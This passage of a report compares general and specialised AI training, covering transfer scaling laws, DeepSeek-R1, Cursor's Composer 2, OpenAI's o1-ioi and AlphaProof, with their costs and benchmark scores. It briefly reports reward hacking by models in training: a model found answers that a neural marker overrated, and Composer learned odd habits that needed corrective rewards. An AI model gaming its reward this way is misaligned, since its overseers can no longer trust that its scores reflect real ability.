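| House cat genome | 0.0007 | 0.0168 | 0.0018 |

For the encyclopedia, the pre-training term has already fallen to 284.8 × 143,000^−0.73, or about 0.05, while the gap is still 2.57. A second thousand examples therefore cuts the loss 11 times as much as a second 143,000 pre-training steps, and more than four times as much as infinite pre-training would. For the mathematics papers, doubling pre-training cuts the loss about twice as much as doubling the examples.

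The variable p must count pre-training steps, although Barnett's text sometimes describes it as tokens. Each step processed about 2.1 million tokens, so if p counted tokens, the fitted pre-training term would be almost zero from the first checkpoint onwards, which would contradict the large gains from pre-training in his curves. He also describes f as both tokens and data points. Data points seems more likely, since he trained in batches of ten, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

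A doubling of pre-training and a doubling of task data rarely cost the same. For a fixed budget, the best plan is the one where the last dollar spent on either lowers the loss equally. Setting the two slopes equal gives

spending on pre-training ÷ spending on task data = α × A × p^−α ÷ [β × (A × p^−α + G)]

With no transfer gap, the best ratio of pre-training spending to task-data spending is α/β. For the encyclopedia's exponents that is 5.9, so about 86 per cent of the budget should go to pre-training. With the encyclopedia's actual gap, a developer whose best plan stops at 143,000 steps should spend about 90 per cent on task data. For the mathematics papers, the task-data share is about 29 per cent. These figures assume that one task bears the whole cost of pre-training. If many tasks share the general model, as in Barnett's argument about one big lump of innovation, each bears a small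 part of that cost and more pre-training becomes worthwhile, but sharing does not close the transfer gap.

### The cat genome and the limits of the fits

Barnett expected the cat genome to have a large transfer gap, because DNA has so little in common with English. The fitted gap was only 0.548, smaller than the one for the statistics textbook. He explained this by the very high E. Most of the genome is effectively noise to a model of this kind, so there is little to learn and pre-training can leave only a small gap. In the extreme case of a file of random digits, a model that had learned that every digit is equally likely could not improve any further.

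A small gap therefore doesn't show that a general model will be good at a task, or even that more pre-training is the best way to improve it. For the genome, doubling task data helps about 24 times as much as doubling pre-training, a more lopsided result than the encyclopedia's. The choice between them depends on how large the gap is relative to the remaining pre-training term. The genome's loss curves were also the most erratic of the five, so its constants are the least reliable.

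Some of the other constants are also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the mathematics gap runs from 0.00 to 0.17. If the true value were zero and the other constants stayed the same, the advantage of doubling pre-training would rise from two to about ten. For the encyclopedia, a version of the formula without E predicted held-out results just as well, so the fit is weak evidence of the best loss a developer could eventually reach. The Enron emails were also part of Pythia's pre-training data, so they are a poor example of a new field.

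The more serious limits concern scale. No run used more than 1,100 examples, and Barnett lacked the computing budget to vary the model's size. Hernandez and Mikami both found that larger models transfer better, so he thought it plausible that the gap shrinks as models grow. If so, each larger general model would make specialising cheaper across many fields at once. He could not test this with his data, and his model, with 2.8 billion parameters, was already small in 2024.

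### Transfer laws from larger experiments

The most extensive later evidence concerns languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. Their formula converts all the text a model has seen into an equivalent amount of text in the target language. Ignoring repeated text, which counts for less each time, it is

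effective data = D_target + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τ_other × D_other

Each τ is the amount of target data that one token of other data is worth. If τ for Spanish were 0.1 when the target is Portuguese, ten tokens of Spanish would be worth one of Portuguese. The loss then falls with effective data and model size in the usual way. The content of the general data matters as well as the amount. Giving three languages their own τ, instead of treating all foreign text alike, raised the share of variation the formula explained in unfamiliar language mixtures from 66 to 82 per cent.

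The team also trained models on two languages at once and measured how long they took to match a model trained on only one. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages. But on average the two languages in a pair interfered with each other slightly, even when they shared a script. Extra languages take up some of a model's limited capacity, though the penalty was smaller in larger models.

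Longpre and colleagues then compared fine-tuning a multilingual model with training from scratch on one language. Fine-tuning did better with fewer than about 144 billion training tokens, and training from scratch did better with more than about 283 billion. In between, the better method depended on the language. The advantage of pre-training therefore runs out, as Hernandez had found with tiny models, but only with a very large amount of data. The University of Florida's health system would need nearly ten years to produce 144 billion tokens of notes. Few fields have close to that much text of their own, though the crossover for medicine or law may come at a different amount of data than it does for languages.

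Newer theory may explain why the crossover exists. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) analyses ridge regression, a much simpler method that fits a weighted sum of inputs while keeping the weights small. There, transfer can increase the rate at which error falls as the target data grow, but only if the general data also grow quickly enough. The paper's tests on language models showed a similar pattern. When the general data stayed fixed, fine-tuning did better with little target data, but training on the target data alone gradually closed the gap as the target data grew.

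*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula from Barnett's for image models, adding separate terms for pre-training data, model size and fine-tuning data. Under this formula, doubling pre-training brings the same improvement whether a developer has a thousand examples of the task or a million, whereas in Barnett's the improvement shrinks as examples accumulate. A developer could therefore reach quite different decisions about how many expert labels to buy, depending on which formula they used. Yang's team found that pre-training data had the most influence and fine-tuning data the least, but their largest model had only 38 million parameters.

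A more practical line of work tries to predict the cost of specialising. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, adapted English and Arabic models to French. Their formula, fitted to models trained on 15 and 31 tokens per parameter, predicted the French loss of models trained on 279. They also used it to plan how much old data to replay so that a model would learn enough French without forgetting too much. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) reports that using small trial models to choose two important training settings reduced the computing used to search for them by up to 92 per cent. Such savings lower the engineering cost of specialising, but not the cost of expert labels.

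### Adding a field's data from the start

All these experiments keep the usual order, with general data first and the field's data last. Researchers at a company that sells data curation for AI training tested a different order in March 2026. They mixed a small amount of specialised data into pre-training from the beginning, repeated it many times, and then fine-tuned as usual on the same data. They used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering music (mostly written as symbols), chemistry and mathematical proofs. The model had a billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens in all.

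Mixing the data in early lowered the final loss by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 per cent for proofs and 0.8 per cent for chemistry. Under a scaling law, even a small fall in loss can take a lot of training. Early mixing matched the best result of ordinary pre-training with 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens for music, 1.56 times fewer for proofs and 1.40 times fewer for chemistry. The models also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, and their accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems was up to 6 percentage points higher.

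The researchers attributed this to overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and gets worse at new ones. Fine-tuning on a small dataset alone began to harm the model after about five passes. When the same data made up 5 per cent of a general mixture, a model could train on it 33 times and still overfit less in the later fine-tuning. The surrounding text seems to stop the model from memorising. Mixing general text back in during fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference. In a test with English-to-Japanese translation, early mixing helped more when the general data contained less Japanese, which suggests that it helps most in fields that ordinary web text covers poorly.

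With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, a long pre-training run repeated the data so often that early mixing could end up worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The best proportion of music fell as training lengthened, from about 10 per cent in short runs to about 2 per cent in the longest.

In its most striking comparison, the company tested its specialised model with 1 billion parameters against an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned. The small model was better for proofs. It closed 81 per cent of the difference between ordinary models of the two sizes for music, but only 23 per cent for chemistry. The small model costs more to create, because somebody has to pre-train it, but less to run. The company estimated that it would break even after about 1 trillion tokens of use. The rule of thumb from the earlier calculation for clinical notes gives a figure closer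 to 300 billion, so the company's estimate is not optimistic.

The Florida health system would take about 67 years to write a trillion tokens of notes, though a busy consumer service could process that many much sooner. The comparison also favours early mixing, because the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the same 200 billion tokens, and companies can now download open-weight models trained on far more. OLMo-1B, the model Springer's team fine-tuned, was trained on 15 times as much. The company that ran the experiment also has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of training data matters early, so the result needs to be repeated by others and with larger models. The case for early mixing is strongest for a developer that was going to pre-train a model anyway, has hundreds of millions of tokens from an unusual field, and expects very heavy use.

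### Whether better general models close the gap

Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, argues that specialised pre-training is losing its value because free general models keep improving. His example is ConfliBERT, a small language model that political scientists pre-trained from scratch on writing about armed conflict. The obvious general alternative at the time was BERT, which Google had trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. ModernBERT, released in late 2024, was trained on 2 trillion, about 600 times as many. Meher reasons that so much general text must include plenty about wars and attacks.

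He fine-tuned ModernBERT to sort descriptions of terrorist incidents into nine types of attack, training it on 170,623 incidents from before 2017 and testing it on 37,709 later ones. The fine-tuning took about four hours on one GPU and cost $5 to $15. ModernBERT labelled 75.46 per cent of the incidents entirely correctly, compared with a published 79.34 per cent for ConfliBERT, which had been fine-tuned for the same task.

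ConfliBERT and ModernBERT often scored close together on common types of attack. On the F1 score, which combines the share of events of a type that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, ConfliBERT scored 0.96 on bombings and ModernBERT 0.95. ModernBERT was slightly ahead on kidnappings. The differences were large for rare events. ConfliBERT scored 0.70 on hijackings and ModernBERT 0.37, even though Meher had made each hijacking count about 136 times as much as a bombing in training. This fits the transfer laws well, since training on related text helps most when examples of the task are scarce.

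The remaining advantage of specialised pre-training extends beyond a few very rare categories. Assassinations made up 7.4 per cent of the test labels, and the training data contained more than 18,000 of them, yet ConfliBERT scored 0.79 on them and ModernBERT 0.66. ConfliBERT correctly identified 483 more. Meher's claim that the advantage is shrinking rests mainly on how much more text newer models were trained on. He did not run the original BERT on the same task, so he measured the gap only once and cannot show a trend. His argument is plausible, but the experiment shows only that a cheap general model came within four points of the specialised one.

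Meher also had six general models classify 2,000 of the incidents without fine-tuning. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 65.85 per cent right, about 10 points less than the fine-tuned ModernBERT on the same sample. The models were small or inexpensive, and Meher gave them only a short instruction and a list of categories. Giving a stronger model worked examples and the database's coding rules would be a fairer test of whether fine-tuning is necessary.

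Gemini matched the fine-tuned models on bombings, but it scored 0.07 on "Unknown", the label that the database's coders use when an attack fits nowhere else. The fine-tuned models scored above 0.6. A general model can learn a great deal about terrorism in training without learning when a particular group of coders would use that label. ModernBERT learned this from 170,623 incidents already labelled in the University of Maryland's database, and the $5 to $15 does not include the cost of labelling them.

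## Reasoning and coding models: DeepSeek-R1 and Cursor's Composer

People had to label those terrorist incidents one at a time. Mathematics problems take less human work, because once somebody has written down the correct answer, a program can mark any number of attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a general model could gain from this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company turned a base model, meaning one fresh from pre-training, into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

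### Learning from marks alone

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Developers usually began the next stage of training by fine-tuning on worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped this for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero. Its researchers suspected that solutions written by people would limit what the model tried, since such solutions often leave out checking and backtracking.

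At each training step, R1-Zero produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program gave credit for a correct final answer, or for code that passed a set of tests, and for laying out the answer in the required format. It did not mark the working. A method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

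The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from the question.

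The method therefore depends heavily on a good base model. A model that solves a question in 15.6 per cent of attempts will get at least one correct answer in 93 per cent of groups of 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts, the figure is only 1.6 per cent, so nearly all the computing is wasted.

At the start of training, R1-Zero scored an average of 15.6 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students. After 10,400 steps it scored 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took a majority vote over several answers. The answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had rewarded only results and format. The improvement for users was smaller than these scores suggest, because the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3,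 built from the same base, already scored 39.2 per cent.

R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training. DeepSeek put the computing cost at $202,000, or less than 4 cents an answer. If people had marked those answers for a dollar each, marking would have cost about as much as the base model. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. It also did not use a neural network to mark reasoning tasks, since a model in training can find answers that the network marks too highly, a problem known as reward hacking.

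### Turning R1-Zero into a product

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at writing. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples generated by R1-Zero, tidied by DeepSeek-V3 and checked by people. It then ran a round of reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work. It fine-tuned the base model on all of these and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

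| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (contest programming) | SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, chat version | 39.2% | 1134 | 42.0% | 86.1% |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 43.2% | 46.6% |
| After first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 1534 | 39.6% | 71.7% |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1687 | 44.6% | 72.0% |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 1746 | 45.6% | 78.1% |
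| R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 49.2% | 83.3% |

The first fine-tuning made the model better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, and the later stages recovered the loss. R1 eventually matched OpenAI's o1, which scored 79.2 per cent on the AIME.

DeepSeek-R1 scored only seven points higher than DeepSeek-V3 in bug repair. Testing an attempted repair takes a long time, which slows reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek had applied little of it to software engineering. For general helpfulness, which has no answer key, the company trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. It used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second round. When it used the helpfulness reward model for longer, the reward kept rising but the language model got worse at contest programming.

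Reasoning also makes each run more expensive, because customers who pay by the token pay for the working as well as the answer. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's collection averaged about 6,100 tokens, or several pages of working.

### What the bill leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training the original model took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. At the same rate, DeepSeek estimated that R1 took 147,000 hours and cost $294,000, made up of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1 itself. The added training therefore cost about 5 per cent as much as the original model.

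Both figures cover chip time for the final training runs. The first excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The second excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. Neither covers salaries, and R1 also needed people to rewrite and check examples.

Trial runs can be a large part of the expense. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model with 32 billion parameters, explains that there is less theory to guide reinforcement learning than pre-training, so developers have to run several experiments to find good settings for each base model. Even for ordinary fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates (how far each update moves the weights), using 256 chips for 36 hours on each. Choosing the learning rate for that stage therefore took about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

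A second published figure looks similarly low, but it covers only reinforcement learning. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists that stage for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters, at three weeks on 512 H800 chips, or about $530,000. The same entry shows that the developer had first continued the base model's pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used for V3 in total.

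Still, R1's added training would have to have cost 19 times its published figure to match V3's published cost. This is fairly strong evidence that the added training was relatively cheap for a developer that already had a base model as good as DeepSeek's.

### A thousand examples, or thirteen numbers

Once one reasoning model exists, training other models to copy its style takes much less computation. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1. Those examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for three passes takes less than a thousandth of the computation of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, by the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token.

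In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples. They picked 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, paired each with a full chain of reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They then controlled how long the model reasoned by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker to stop it early, or adding the word "Wait" to make it continue when it would otherwise have stopped. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model, by up to 27 per cent on contest mathematics.

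Forcing longer reasoning raised the AIME score from 50 to 57 per cent, or two more correct answers on the 2024 contest's 30 problems. The experiment is better evidence that a few good examples help than that adding the word "Wait" does. It also started with a model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and a person or a stronger model had to supply the 1,000 chains of reasoning.

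Reinforcement learning can work with very small changes to a model. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA adapters, the smallest kind, matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Based on its estimate of one bit of information per attempt, the company predicted that an adapter could also reproduce R1-Zero, but it did not test this. *Tina* used reinforcement learning with LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and produced reasoning models competitive with others built on the same base, using a small fraction of the compute.

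Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the v numbers, and many matrices in the network can share them. A Qwen model with about 7.6 billion parameters scored 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes.

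How much of this was improvement is unclear. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent, but its results table lists 88.2 per cent, which would leave a gain of about three points. The harder tests are more informative. Across six sets of problems, the average score rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 when the whole model was trained. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

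At this size, fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 91 per cent for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because a worked solution makes the model learn every detail of the wording, relevant or not, while a mark shows only whether the answer was right. Models from Meta's Llama family needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform as well. Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, and the researchers tested only mathematics.

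A 26-byte update takes very little storage or bandwidth, but producing it takes much more computation. The GSM8K training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the full model had to generate 90,000 answers.

### Whether the ability was already there

Twenty-six bytes can hold about 26 letters of English text. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly have changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) similarly concludes from the s1 experiment that reasoning ability is latent in the pre-trained weights.

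The best-known case for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which looks at how many problems a model can solve in many attempts, as well as how often it succeeds on the first. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts. A user who asks once will probably conclude that it can't solve the problem, but over 100 attempts it has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once. Reinforcement learning might raise the success rate to 60 per cent without giving the model any new ability.

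The paper reports roughly this. The trained models used lines of reasoning that the base models could already produce, and the range of problems they could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could give the smaller model reasoning patterns it did not have.

DeepSeek's description of its base model fits this account fairly well. The pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says training on this text let the base model generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen.

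The opposing view is that the result depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training on a curriculum, in which the problems come in a planned order. A much larger training run, for Cursor's coding model Composer 2, also provides evidence for this view. Cursor measured both the average score and the best score among several attempts, and both rose throughout reinforcement learning. It concluded that training had widened the range of problems the model could solve. That is a reasonable reading, but the base model may already have been able to solve those problems on rare attempts. A solution that it finds once in 10,000 attempts will look new in a test that allows only a few dozen.

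For a buyer, drawing out an existing ability can be almost as useful as adding a new one. In the invented example, the base model needs 50 attempts on average to solve the problem, and the trained model needs fewer than two. The buyer also doesn't have to work out which of the 50 answers is correct. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws them out matters more for predicting further gains. If it mostly draws out abilities from pre-training, a developer who keeps training the same base model should eventually see smaller gains, and will need a better base model or new knowledge in the old one.

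### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor, which sells a code editor, paid for both. It released Composer 2 in March 2026 for agentic software engineering, in which a model reads and edits files, runs commands and looks at the results over many steps. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the company's research team, describes the training. Cursor began with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a public statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

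Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on text that was mostly code. To check that this helped, the team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of the same training and then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also earned higher rewards after it. So loss helped to predict the result of the later stage, although by itself it is a poor guide to whether a model is useful.

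Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning on simulated Cursor sessions. The tasks matched common user requests, and the model had the same tools as in the finished product. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine with a browser, and Cursor ran a copy of its production servers so that tools such as code search would behave as they do for customers. One cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these environments. Cursor's training software spread the work over chips in three regions, and the company's engineers wrote their own low-level code for the calculations.

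Cursor also had to reward more than correct code. It added terms for coding style, communication and proper use of tools, and it penalised effort, most heavily on easy tasks. It added some rewards in response to bad habits that appeared during training. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. People had to notice these habits before they could design rewards to correct them.

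According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model was spent on the base. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much computing as the base, whereas R1's added training cost about 5 per cent as much as its base. Robinson's remark, made on social media, is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's table, and it does not separate continued pre-training from reinforcement learning.

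Cursor has not published its computing costs. If the computing for Kimi K2.5 cost about as much as DeepSeek's published figure for V3, three times that would be roughly $17 million, nearly 60 times the figure for R1. This is only a rough estimate of scale, and it excludes the cost of engineers.

### What the training bought

Cursor compared Composer 2 with its base model and with frontier models, the most capable general models available at the time. The first column below shows scores on CursorBench, which the company made from its own engineers' coding sessions. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the score Cursor used and the second is the model developer's own.

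| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug repair in several programming languages, it gained nearly nine points over the base model when tested in Cursor's software, but less than one point over the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. Some of the specialisation may therefore have taught the model to work well inside Cursor's editor.

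CursorBench is still useful, because customers use the model in Cursor's editor. It also has advantages over the public tests. Its requests are vaguer, with a median of 390 characters, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench. The tasks are private, so models cannot have memorised them from public code. But Cursor chose the tasks, wrote the software that ran them and trained its model in that software, so the comparison with outside models probably favours Composer. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Composer 2 scored 13 points lower than OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4.

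Composer 2's clearer advantage was price. *Cursor’s new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5* lists it at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4 and $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6. At those prices, a coding task that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $0.75 with Composer 2 and $4 with GPT-5.4. If Composer's price covers the cost of running it, the saving of $3.25 per task repays $17 million after about five million tasks. Discounts for repeated input would raise that number, but Digital Applied reports that Cursor's annual revenue had passed $1 billion by November 2025, so the company could plausibly reach five million tasks fairly soon.

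### Paying to keep up

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, two months after Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the new model followed the same recipe, and that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task. The standard price did not change, but Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) notes that interactive users get a faster version by default, at $3 and $15 per million tokens. That is no cheaper than GPT-5.4's listed price in March.

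Handy AI also says that 85 per cent of the computing for Composer 2.5 was Cursor's own. Both versions started from the same Kimi checkpoint, so if the two percentages count the same things, the computing for Cursor's training grew from 3 times the base's to about 5.7 times. The 85 per cent figure may be an outside estimate, since another post by Digital Applied (2026) attributes it to an analysis by DataCamp, an online training company.

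That post also describes a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2. The CursorBench score rose from 38.0 for Composer 1 to 44.2 for Composer 1.5. That looks like a small gain for twenty times as much reinforcement learning, though the two versions may have differed in other ways. Composer 2 then gained another 17 points, but it was trained differently, including with continued pre-training. This is what one would expect if the base model limits how much reinforcement learning can eventually add, although three versions of one product are too few to establish it.

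These figures are also among the few public clues to how reinforcement-learning budgets grew in 2025 and 2026. The published run for MiniMax-M1 took 258,000 chip-hours, compared with 147,000 for everything in R1, and Cursor then used more compute on further training than its base model had needed. None of these figures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they are weak evidence of how fast budgets grew at the largest laboratories.

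Some of Cursor's extra expense would have arisen even without rivals, because a coding task may take hundreds of tool calls in a full virtual machine, whereas a program can mark a contest problem almost at once. Competition added to the expense. R1's cheap training started with a base model that had received no reinforcement learning and brought it to the level of a leading model, but Cursor had to improve on a good open-weight model while OpenAI and Anthropic improved theirs. In Cursor's own March 2026 comparison, Composer 1.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5.2, which was no longer OpenAI's best model.

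A company that only wants reliable help with its own checkable work can stop after the first, cheaper gain. Cursor can't easily stop there, because its customers can choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic instead.

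## Programming contests, olympiad mathematics and chess

OpenAI has also overtaken one of its own specialised models with a general one. In 2024 it adapted o1, its general reasoning model, to compete in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, and called the result o1-ioi. By February 2025 a newer general model, o3, had scored almost twice as many points on the same problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the two models, gives scores for several stages of the specialisation, which show how much each stage added.

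### How o1-ioi chose its answers

OpenAI first continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with more practice in C++ and in the format the contest requires. The rest of the specialisation was software built around the model. Each IOI problem is divided into subtasks worth part of the points, and a contestant's best attempt at each subtask counts. In 2024 contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each problem. A model can write far more than that in the time allowed, so OpenAI needed a way to choose which programs to submit.

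For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate solutions. It also wrote code to generate random test inputs and to check whether they obeyed the subtask's rules. It kept 256 inputs that passed at least three-quarters of the checks and ran every candidate on them. It put candidates that gave identical outputs on all 256 in the same cluster, since they probably did the same thing.

The system then scored each program with a learned scoring function and took off points for errors on the generated inputs or on the contest's public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years. The system went through the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster for each. It stopped submitting programs for a subtask once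 that subtask had full marks.

OpenAI measured the effect of these steps in simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players. In the Elo system used for chess, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

so a player who is 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

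| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors below it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier general model without reasoning training | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialising raised the Codeforces rating by 541 points. Extra training added 134 points, and the simplest piece of software, which threw out programs that failed the public tests, added 285. All the clustering and scoring added only 122. The general o3 scored 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi without any of this procedure. If Codeforces ratings behave like Elo ratings, o3 would finish above o1-ioi about 95 per cent of the time.

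The choice of programs greatly affected the results on the olympiad's own problems. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | How the programs were chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Full procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | The 50 attempts that used the most computing | 395.64 |

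Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions, o1-ioi finished in the 49th percentile, although the thousands of programs it generated included enough good ones to win a gold medal. The hand-built procedure for choosing which programs to submit scored 57 points more than random choice, while unlimited submission scored 206 more than random choice.

For o3, OpenAI sampled only 1,024 programs per problem, without dividing the problem into subtasks. On hard problems, o3 often wrote a second, slower but simpler program and checked its first program's outputs against it. OpenAI's engineers had built a version of this check into o1-ioi's software, but o3 learned it during reinforcement learning.

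This is good evidence that the selection procedure soon became unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that ability from other subjects carried over to programming, because o3 had received much more reinforcement learning than o1, and programming problems are an obvious choice for such training because a program can mark the answers. OpenAI also tested o3 after the contest, using a version with more recent training data, although that data ended before the contest took place. It did not report how o3 would have scored with o1-ioi's selection software, which might have helped o3 too.

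The paper gives no costs for either model. It credits two people with training the IOI model and six with preparing data, so the labour may have been modest by OpenAI's standards. But o1-ioi was useful only for one kind of contest, while o3 also scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of bug repair. A company would have had to value the 2024 contest very highly to recover even a small investment in o1-ioi before o3 replaced it.

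### AlphaProof, and the general models that followed

Google DeepMind built its mathematics specialist, AlphaProof, on a much larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it writes proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A user proves a statement in Lean by entering commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. A small trusted program then checks the whole proof. AlphaProof treats proving a statement as a game in which it loses a point for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

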